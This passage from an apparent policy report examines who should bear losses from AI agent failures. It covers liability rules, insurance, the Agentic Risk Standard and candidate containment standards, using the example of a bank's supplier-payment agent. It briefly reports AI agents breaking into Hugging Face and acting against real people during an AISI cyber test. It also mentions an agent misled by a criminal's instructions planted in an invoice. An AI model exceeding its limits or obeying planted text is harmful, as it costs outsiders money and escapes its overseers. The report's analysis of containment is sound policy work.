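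But a bank cannot retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's permission check, so this rule would sometimes make it pay for failures it could not prevent. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability for deployers (liability without fault) could impede the use of agents if firms have no practical way to manage the exposure. The usual reply is that the bank chose the product, and that a liable bank would reject weak products or insist on better terms. This is convincing for a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase, but less so for a rural hospital, which mostly has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

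Others would make the developer liable, since it can correct a fault in the model once for everybody. But a developer cannot see how each customer uses the model, so it might charge careful banks for the mistakes of careless ones, or forbid payment work. A bank that expected the developer to cover every loss would also have less reason to hold large payments for approval. Supporters can narrow the rule so that the developer pays only for faults that would have appeared in any sensible deployment. That removes most of the unfairness, but somebody then has to prove where the fault lay, and the developer holds much of the evidence.

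In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, Free Press Journal reports. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

Dividing the loss by degree of control seems fairer than either rule, and it fits how the parties divide the work. But after a failure, each party gains by blaming the others, and the suppliers could wait years for their money. To avoid this, the suppliers would collect the full amount from the bank, which would then recover from the vendor and the developer according to what each controlled. The EU directive already works much like this when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage.

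That arrangement looks like the most workable of the three, but the contracts described above would have to change. A vendor could no longer cap its contribution at a year's fees when outsiders had lost money, and each company would have to hand over its logs. The bank would still bear the vendor's share if the vendor went bankrupt.

### The card industry's liability shift

The US move to chip cards is a precedent for shifting losses to speed up the adoption of a control. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a US shop. Chip cards made counterfeiting much harder, but they worked only if banks issued them and shops bought terminals that could read them, even though the terminals mostly protected the banks' money.

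From 1 October 2015, the card networks placed the loss on whichever side had not adopted the chip. If the customer had a chip card and the shop could only read the magnetic stripe, the shop's side paid. If both sides had adopted the chip, the issuing bank paid as before. The networks wrote this into the rules that banks and shops accept to handle cards, though no law required it. Visa had given about four years' notice.

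Visa counted roughly 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by mid-2018. It reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. The timing suggests that the liability shift caused much of the growth in chip-card acceptance, though some shops would have upgraded anyway after the large data thefts of 2013 and 2014.

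The change hurt some shops that had bought terminals but could not switch them on until an outside party certified them. In the meantime, they paid for the fraud, and a group of merchants sued the networks over this in 2016. Petrol stations had their deadline moved from 2017 to 2021 because their pumps were expensive to replace, which suggests that hospitals and utilities with old equipment may also need more time. Criminals also moved online, where the chip gave no protection. According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

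Containment lacks several things that made the shift possible. It is easy to check whether a terminal reads chips, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a bank has contained its agent. The networks could trace each fraudulent purchase to one card and one shop, and such purchases were common enough for a shop to learn quickly how much its old terminal cost it. Agent failures are rarer and harder to trace. The card rules also bound nearly everyone who could lose money, except cardholders, whom other rules already protected. No common rules of this kind bind the payment agent's suppliers and the vendor's developer.

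The precedent fits best where a network already connects the parties. Card networks could decide who pays when a customer's own agent makes a purchase, and favour whichever side had checked the agent's identity and permissions. Bank of America is waiting for a protocol close to this.

### Prices, levies and subsidies

Liability is only one way to make the bank take outsiders' losses into account. In the original example, the bank would lose $120,000 a year on containment, while outsiders would gain $720,000. The outsiders could cover the bank's loss and still be far better off, but no single supplier has a reason to pay for something the others would get for free.

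The bank or the vendor could recover the cost by raising prices. This works best if competitors face the same cost, since otherwise customers may choose a cheaper, less protected service. Regulated utilities can recover the cost more easily, because their regulators can let them add approved spending to customers' bills. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission created special rate treatment for some voluntary cybersecurity investments by power companies. Hospitals have much less freedom to raise prices, since public programmes such as Medicare set many of them.

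An industry levy spreads the cost across every firm in a sector. It could pay for shared monitoring, or for the no-fault compensation that Haykel calls a "net", which pays victims quickly without requiring them to prove who was to blame. The United States already compensates people for certain vaccine injuries this way, using a tax on each dose. Suppliers would be much better off under such a fund than under negligence law. But if every bank pays the same levy whether or not it contains its agents, the levy gives banks no incentive to buy containment. Charging more to banks that don't contain their agents would restore the incentive. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation similarly charges riskier banks more for deposit insurance.

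Haykel's "carrot" is immunity from liability for firms that adopt measures such as outside audits and disclosure. It can make containment attractive without public spending, but victims lose legal claims, and a firm that has secured immunity has little reason to improve its controls further.

A public subsidy does not affect those claims. A subsidy of more than $120,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of containment, would change the large bank's decision. But taxpayers would be paying a profitable company to protect its own suppliers, and some of the money would go to banks that would have bought containment anyway. The case for a subsidy is stronger for small public hospitals and water companies, which cannot easily raise prices or absorb a large judgment. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local governments' cybersecurity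 and $250 million for rural and municipal electric utilities.

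## What insurers can and cannot pay for

Insurance could push banks towards containment without using public money. Banks already buy policies against theft, cyberattacks and customers' claims, and an insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to care how well the bank controls it.

For the payment agent, the insurer would first check whether the agent has its own credential, who approves large payments and how quickly someone reads the alerts. It would then estimate how often the agent will fail and what a failure will cost, and charge less if the controls are good. It might refuse cover until the bank fixes a serious weakness, such as an agent that can change suppliers' bank details. If the agent later sent money to the wrong accounts, the insurer would pay the claim, investigate the cause and use the findings to revise what it requires of other banks.

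Insurers have helped make other fields safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims data to find out which practices were dangerous. Anaesthetists who adopted the safer practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Over about two decades, patients' death rate fell tenfold, to roughly one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though the insurers were probably only one cause. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

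### Where the process breaks for agents

Insurers usually cannot see how a customer uses AI. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London said so in a 2025 survey, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS. Nearly half of the surveyed underwriters still believed that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only about a fifth of firms in a Deloitte survey claimed mature governance of AI agents.

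Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers' questionnaires often miss how a customer has configured a control. A bank could truthfully answer that its agent has a permission check even if the check lets the agent edit every supplier's record.

Insurers have difficulty setting premiums because there are few past claims, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS lists AI-related losses from 812 Canadian dollars, for the Air Canada chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Past claims also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the coding tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, or increases about eightfold over a one-year policy. If the vendor replaces the model in March, a premium set in January is still based on the previous model.

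An insurer that wants to require fixes has to know which ones work. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on this for AI beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Insurers should be able to learn it from claims, but in cyber insurance the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because a court could use that record against the customer.

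The most serious problem is that many policyholders can fail at once. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks like the one in the example, each with a 5% yearly chance of a failure that costs it $16 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays for about 50 a year, or $800 million, and the total is rarely far from that. If every failure comes from one shared fault, the insurer pays nothing in most years but $16 billion, or 20 years of expected claims, in a year when the fault occurs. The average yearly payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the second.

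Insurers judge new risks against nine standard criteria. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, found that generative AI failed three of them outright, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what it is insuring.

### The insurers' retreat

Most of insurers' exposure to agents is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still have to pay for its failures. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90% in March 2026. Insurers did not price these policies with agents in mind, and many are now securing the right to exclude AI from them.

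In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI. Its exclusion for general business liability took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's wording is especially broad. It excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff merely mentions AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

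These figures show how many insurers want the option of an exclusion, but nobody seems to have counted the policies that contain one. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, think the alarm is exaggerated because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies. CSIS is more worried, but part of the remedy it recommends is a system of licensed AI auditors promoted by its sponsor, Fathom.

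General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the January exclusion matters more to a hospital than to a bank that has paid the wrong account. The bank would claim on its crime, cyber or professional policies, but these may not cover what an agent does if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

A few specialists are instead offering cover for AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for errors and underperformance. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported the launch of AIUC, which offers up to $50 million. AIUC's limit would be enough for the $40 million failure in the example, but Trout and colleagues consider current limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments.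 They also describe the products as expensive and often narrow. For instance, a policy add-on from AXA XL covers firms that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use another company's service, as most banks and hospitals do.

AIUC ties its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it wrote and revises every quarter. To be certified, a company has to pass an audit of its technical and organisational controls every year and reach set scores in outside tests every quarter. The standard prescribes specific controls, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources. But it has none for cloud hosts or model developers, so a certificate for the payment agent would provide little evidence of the host's isolation or the developer's monitoring.

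AIUC therefore profits from the policy and decides who qualifies for it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, two of whom founded AIUC, argues that insurance rewards safe practice and punishes recklessness. This is partly right, because an insurer that certifies weak agents has to pay when they fail. However, a young company needs customers now, while the claims may arrive years later and its financial backers may bear most of them. Underwriters Laboratories is a respectable precedent for the arrangement. Property insurers founded it in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and it later became independent of their funding.

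### The eight-part proposal

Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry builds eight things together.

| Part | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pooling reports of failures and near misses in one format | Insurers treat claims data as a competitive advantage |
| Research on shared faults | Modelling how one fault spreads, and tracking which customers rely on which suppliers | Everyone benefits, so no single firm wants to pay |
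| Standards | Supporting detailed, auditable requirements for agents | Requirements date within months |
| Contract wording | Stating plainly which AI losses a policy covers | Insurers define the key terms differently |
| Choosing customers | Replacing yearly questionnaires with audits and repeated attack tests | The work is slow and needs specialists |
| Pricing | Using test results and measured AI use in place of claims history | The charge for shared faults is very uncertain |
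| Monitoring | Rechecking controls during the policy, later with data from hosts and developers | Hosts and developers must agree to share the data |
| Response and claims | Sending specialists to stop a failing agent, then finding the cause | Few people have the skills, and the logs may be missing |

Pricing insurance from test results is the most promising of these ideas. An insurer can attack a copy of the payment agent a thousand times without waiting for a real bank to lose money. It can learn how bad a failure could get from these attacks, and how often failures happen from simulations of ordinary work. The insurer still has to guess how closely the simulated invoices resemble the bank's real ones.

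Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, to limit their exposure to faults that many policyholders share. If a bank's payment agent then misreads an invoice, someone has to establish whether the model or the vendor's software was at fault, perhaps by rerunning the same request on the model alone. That requires the right logs, and the vendor will have kept them only if a standard or an insurer required them beforehand. The exclusion also leaves the bank to cover losses from model faults, which are the failures it can do least to prevent.

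Monitoring could help a bank if the agent's developer or host told the insurer which tools the agent calls, how often it moves money and whether it triggers human intervention when it should. This would bring together some of the information now split between four companies. A hospital would first have to decide who may see the patient data in those records.

The 2030 date looks optimistic. Trout and colleagues concede that competition works against most of the plan. Large cyber insurers also formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies.

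### Catastrophic losses

For the largest losses, even the full plan would not be enough. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, such as the failure of a widely used supplier, and almost none for anything bigger. They discuss four additions:

- A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, would have the leading AI developers insure and inspect each other.
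- Catastrophe bonds would pass some of the risk to investors, who lose their money if the disaster happens. These are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.
- Special liability rules could make developers pay for certain disasters without proof of fault, and spread what a bankrupt developer could not pay across the industry.
- The government would cover losses beyond what the industry could bear.

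CSIS favours an insurance structure for AI similar to the one for US nuclear power, where private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the plant operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides further backing. But it sees a difficulty in copying that scheme, which covers about a hundred reactors at known sites, where an accident is easy to recognise. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of firms with no common regulator, and they might argue for years about whether the losses came from one event. The drugmaker Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack, because the insurers said it counted as an act of war.

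After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because their lenders required that coverage. After a large AI failure, insurers could similarly withdraw coverage from banks and hospitals that had come to depend on agents, which is a clear reason to prepare early.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make most AI systems safer, because insurers had more than two decades to improve cybersecurity and largely failed. Cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions. Insurers also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. In a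 longer study that CSIS summarises, Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing the ransoms.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that the sceptics underrate later developments in cyber insurance. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). He also argues that even crude premiums discourage risk, because a firm that does more of a risky activity pays more. Such premiums may slow the spread of agents, but they give a bank no reason to contain the agents it already has.

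The figures from cyber insurance are at best weak evidence that insurers reduce their customers' losses. Trout and colleagues compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as a sign that careful insurers reduced their customers' losses, but those insurers may have picked safer customers or charged more. A German survey found that insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This is a better comparison, but firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

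Multi-factor authentication is better evidence for the optimists. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. But Trout and colleagues themselves think insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge by requiring it much earlier.

On balance, the sceptics are more convincing about what insurers do without government intervention. Once losses have alarmed insurers, they can probably get more companies to adopt controls that are easy to check. In a containment layer, these might include a separate credential for each agent, or a rule that a person approves every new payee. Insurers would find it much harder to check whether a monitor would detect an unusual series of payments. Both sides want governments to require more incident reporting, which would give insurers some of the data they lack.

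### What a premium discount can return

Even an insurer with full information would still be limited by the bank's small share of the losses. In the example, containment cuts the bank's own expected loss from $800,000 to $320,000 a year. An insurer that covered the bank's own losses at cost would charge those amounts as premiums, so it could offer a discount of at most $480,000, which is less than the $600,000 the containment layer costs.

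Actual discounts may be smaller. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on safety inspection results.

| Discount on an $800,000 premium | Returned to the bank | Containment cost still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the top of the cyber range | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 40%, the top of the nuclear range | $320,000 | $280,000 |
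| 60%, the whole fall in expected claims | $480,000 | $120,000 |

A real premium also includes the insurer's expenses and profit. If these charges rise and fall with expected claims, the discount can exceed $480,000, but the excess only reduces charges the bank would not pay if it were uninsured.

Insurance can also weaken a bank's financial incentive to use containment. Suppose the insurer bases the premium on the bank's revenue and the bank pays only the first $2 million of any loss. Containment then saves the bank 3% of $2 million, or $60,000 a year, because the insurer receives the rest of the benefit.

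The insurer could instead refuse to cover an uncontained agent. The bank would then pay $320,000 for the policy and $600,000 for the controls, a total of $920,000. A rival insurer could offer the same cover for $800,000 with no conditions, and the bank would save $120,000 by switching. An insurer can keep the condition only if all other insurers impose it too, which is why Trout and colleagues want reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) to set minimum requirements.

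If suppliers and customers can recover $5 million from the bank, as in the earlier example, and the policy covers those claims, the largest discount rises to $630,000 and containment becomes worth its cost. In this case the liability rule corrects the incentive, and the insurer passes it on to the bank through the discount.

An insurer could also correct part of the problem by covering the victims. Trout gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole street and so gains when one house becomes safer. If the bank's insurer also covered $4 million of the $24 million that outsiders lose, containment would save it another $120,000 a year, just enough to fund the rest of the cost. But the suppliers would need policies that pay when a customer's money arrives late, and enough of them would have to choose the bank's insurer.

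### The Agentic Risk Standard

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose protection for each job an agent does instead of a yearly policy. Their Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding and releasing money. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, and staff of t54.ai, a start-up that publishes the standard's software.

For a job such as writing a report, where only the agent's fee is at risk, the fee goes into escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone. The agent's provider receives the fee once an evaluator confirms the work meets the agreed terms. Otherwise, the customer gets it back.

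Jobs that move the customer's own money need more protection, because the money has to leave before anyone can check the result. In the worked example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The customer and the provider sign an agreement that defines success and sets a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter, who accepts the risk of failure for a price, asks the customer for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
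3. Once both have paid and the required parties have approved, the system releases the $10.
4. The provider submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the agreement.
5. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the customer recovers the fee and claims the loss up to a limit, and the provider may forfeit the collateral.

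If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, a person must explicitly accept the whole risk before the money moves. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing transactions made by AI agents, builds on standards of this kind and would connect them to a wider range of payment systems.

For the payment agent, the risk of losing the collateral would give the vendor a reason to build finer permissions. The release step would also work as an approval control. But when a software assistant acts for the customer, the underwriter's consent can replace the person's, so a payment could go out without any human review. A receipt proves only that money reached an account, and the evaluator would need the bank's records to know whether the account belonged to the supplier.

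The standard leaves the underwriter to price the risk. With $1 of collateral, the underwriter in the example stands to lose $9 for a premium of $0.20, so it breaks even if about one job in 45 loses everything. Nobody knows whether a real agent would fail more or less often than that. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers see accurate pricing as the real bottleneck. The standard also reimburses only the customer who ordered the job. The bank could recover a misdirected payment, but a supplier who had to borrow because the money came late could not file a claim.

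## Who writes the standards

An underwriter who prices insurance for a payment agent and a risk officer who approves the agent both need an agreed test of whether it is contained. AIUC-1 provides one, but a company that sells the insurance wrote it. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published or promised about a dozen alternatives, several since the incidents of 2026. So far none appears to set a pass mark that a bank could apply to an agent in daily use.

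### From a problem to a test

A containment standard begins with a problem, such as agents paying accounts that do not belong to suppliers. Its authors have to turn that problem into something a stranger can check, which takes roughly five steps:

1. They agree on terms and scope, including what counts as an agent and what makes an account "verified".
2. They set an objective, here that an agent cannot pay an account no employee has verified.
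3. They write a requirement. The payment system must reject any payment from an agent's credential to an account outside the verified list, and only an employee's credential can add to the list.
4. They devise a test. A tester sends 1,000 payments to unverified accounts through every connection the agent has. The product passes if no payment goes through and the log shows all 1,000 attempts.
5. They publish a draft, collect comments and trial results, revise the text and put it to whoever has to approve it.

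Much of the official guidance on agents stops at the second step. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible". An auditor could hardly fail anyone on that sentence, because it leaves open who decides what is possible. Such flexible wording is sensible in advice to laboratories with very different systems, and it causes trouble only if an insurer or a regulator later treats the advice as a standard.

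NIST is still working on the first step, a common vocabulary for later standards. On 9 November it released a draft that covers attacks on AI systems, including agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

The definitions in a standard can change what it protects. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an incident where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, and they give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. But they count an action as instructed if an attacker's text prompted it. So a payment agent that misdirects money through its own error causes a control incident, while one that follows a criminal's instructions in an invoice generally does not. A containment standard for banks would need a broader definition, because the bank loses the same money either way and the same permission check would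 have stopped both payments.

### How long each route takes

Governments publish guidance quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the three US agencies had published their practices by 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes these practices as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where companies test AI models. Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*.

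Canada moved at a similar pace. In mid-October, The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reported that an international group of scientists, including dozens of Canadian academics, was calling for better containment. Late in the year, Canada's national AI safety institute published guidance on containing agents. Guidance like this appears within months because a few experts write it and nobody has to vote on it or prove that its requirements can be tested.

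NIST's usual route is slower because it consults widely. Its AI centre, CAISI, had found that worries about agent security were holding back adoption inside US government agencies, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*. CAISI asked the public for information in January 2026, with replies due by 9 March, and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. One reply, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), proposed a technical design for overseeing agents as they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents.

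In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. The agency published its findings nearly six months later, on 2 November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST still lists clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users as future work, although the current division of labour is already delaying containment.

A complete NIST framework takes even longer. The agency took about 18 months, from July 2021 to January 2023, to go from its first request for comments to version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026.

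International standards commonly take about three years to develop. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies propose a topic, experts draft the text, and the national bodies comment and vote, usually more than once. AI tools change every few months, so a standard that names particular products or methods could be out of date by the time it is published.

### The delay in Europe

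The EU AI Act depends on formal standards more than US policy does. It sets general duties, such as an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce these standards by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures, such as letting a draft skip its final vote if the earlier vote was positive. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

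The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties, which had been due to apply in August 2026. The July amendment moved them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the committee fails to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

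Several of the planned standards are relevant to containment, including those on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. But they are for high-risk systems, so they would cover a bank's loan-screening agent but probably not its agent that pays suppliers. The postponement also reduces the pressure on vendors. A vendor that expected to have to prove by August 2026 that its stop function worked now has at least 16 more months, and a bank that buys the product in the meantime can't ask for a certificate of compliance with a standard that does not yet carry legal weight.

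### The other candidates

NIST's most promising work for a bank is probably its control overlays. NIST already has a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls, which US federal agencies have to use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for organisations that use single agents and one for those that use several agents working together. Because each control in the catalogue already has an assessment procedure, an overlay could reach the fourth step faster than a text written from scratch.

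The agency's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it proposed a demonstration project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and it has since been explaining its thinking in a series of blog posts. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in late October. Design principles help vendors plan products, but a bank can't yet test a product against them.

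Some of the identity standards it could draw on come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that writes the internet's protocols. Its OAuth protocol, from 2012, lets a customer give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. An extension, which took about five years and was published in 2020, lets a credential name both the customer and the program acting for the customer. Banks can't see this information when an outside agent logs in with a borrowed password. Protocols are easy to test by checking whether programs written by different companies work together. But they only convey an agent's rights accurately and don't determine whether the agent should have them.

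ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can get certified against. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and reviews. A certified bank has shown that it has a process for deciding what its payment agent may do, but that process could still produce permissions that are far too broad.

FINOS, an open-source foundation whose members include large banks and their technology suppliers, publishes the banks' own candidate for a standard, a catalogue of AI risks in finance with a countermeasure for each. In late 2025 it added risks specific to agents, with countermeasures such as limiting an agent's authority and protecting its credentials.

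Companies can also set a standard by selling a product that others copy. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia has presented a reference design for deploying OpenShell, its software for containing agents, and that Microsoft and Red Hat have described templates for their own products. The parts are familiar to IT departments, though according to the article the cost and management effort look high for now. A bank could start building from this design now and learn how to assemble the controls, but it would not learn how strict to make them.

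The Canadian guidance instead starts from risk. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed it for the national institute as a playbook that each organisation can adapt to its own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. A credit union and a power company can therefore both use it, but two banks that follow it could end up with quite different controls.

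ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, published a short guide called *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* on 30 October. It belongs to a series that summarises good practice for security professionals and points them to longer guides for details.

| Candidate | Who writes it | What it covers | How testable it is | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative, with identity work | NIST, with industry | Security, identity and compatibility of agents | Not yet; still principles and consultation | No |
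| Control overlays | NIST, after public comment | Security of AI systems, including agents in use | Potentially high; the underlying controls have assessment procedures | Not on private firms; federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue |
| October 2026 practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | Incidents in training and evaluation, mainly | Mixed; some are specific, others depend on judgement | No |
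| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (draft) | NIST | Managing AI risk across an organisation | Low, if it resembles version 1.0 | No, if it resembles version 1.0 |
| Canadian containment guidance | Academic researchers, for the national institute | Keeping agents from causing harm beyond their tasks | Limited; each organisation adapts it | No |
| *Securing AI testing environments* | Australian Signals Directorate | Higher-risk tests of AI cyber capabilities | Mixed; a shutdown drill is easy to check, threat modelling is not | No |
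| *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* | ANSSI | Security of agent systems | Probably low, as a summary of good practice | No |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Meant to support formal assessment | Voluntary, with a legal presumption for those who follow them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | How an organisation manages AI | High for the process, low for the agent | Only through contracts or regulators |
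| IETF protocols | Individual engineers | How programs prove identity and carry permissions | High | Only through contracts or regulators |
| AI governance framework | FINOS | AI risks and countermeasures in finance | Mixed | No |

The candidate standards that are easiest to test have the narrowest scope. The IETF can specify exactly how an agent presents its credential because it leaves out almost everything else a risk officer worries about.

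### From the laboratory to the bank

The governments that moved fastest wrote mainly for laboratories, because that is where the incidents happened. *Securing AI testing environments* is for organisations that assess the cyber capabilities of AI models or test the models for use in cyber defence, and explicitly excludes the production environments where agents do their normal work. NIST, NSA and CISA write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add only that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

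Much of this advice would apply to a bank. The Australian advice includes short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and a tested emergency shutdown. The US agencies want organisations to route network access through a monitored gateway, run incident drills and assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. All of these measures make sense for an agent that pays suppliers.

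Other advice fits banks poorly. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which suits a laboratory that can delete a machine after each test but not a bank that has to keep its ledger. The agencies also want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after its own agents acted against real people during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. AISI reported the incident in August and could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October. A bank whose payment agent was off for that long would need enough staff to pay every supplier by hand.

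Daily operation also raises questions that rarely come up in a laboratory. If the vendor replaces the model, somebody has to decide whether the bank must repeat its tests before the next day's payments. The bank needs a limit on how many held payments one employee reviews in a day, since reviewers miss more as requests increase. It also needs a maximum time for a person to respond to an overnight alert, and a way to find out which payments went out before a shutdown.

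Several documents do address agents in use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four for organisations that govern their own agents: the Five Eyes guidance, Singapore's framework, a field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), and a list of the ten main risks of agent applications from OWASP (a software security non-profit). FINOS and the OCC's supervisory framework add material specific to banks, and the French guide is another candidate.

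These documents give a bank plenty of advice but no threshold for passing. OWASP's list identifies what might go wrong but doesn't set requirements, and the OCC's framework sets no threshold either. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies concede that existing frameworks miss some of the risks unique to agents, and they advise organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

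The reasons for this are scientific as well as institutional. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that researchers often have no agreed way to describe the failures of even a single agent, estimate how common they are, or prevent them. It is hard to set a pass mark for a failure that nobody can measure. This is much less of a problem for simpler controls, because checking that an agent has its own credential, or that it cannot edit its own logs, requires no new science. A first standard for daily operation could cover these controls and leave the quality of monitoring for a later version. NIST's overlays for agents look like the best place for it.

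### Choosing an author

AI developers know the most about how agents fail. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has published a brief on agent security that covers attacks through planted text, accidental harm to users and the danger that an agent inside a company becomes an insider threat. But people who write standards tend to write down what they already do. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that the leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. A standard drafted by those developers might well have recorded this as normal practice. Johnson also reports that the three US agencies cautioned against relying on AI monitoring alone.

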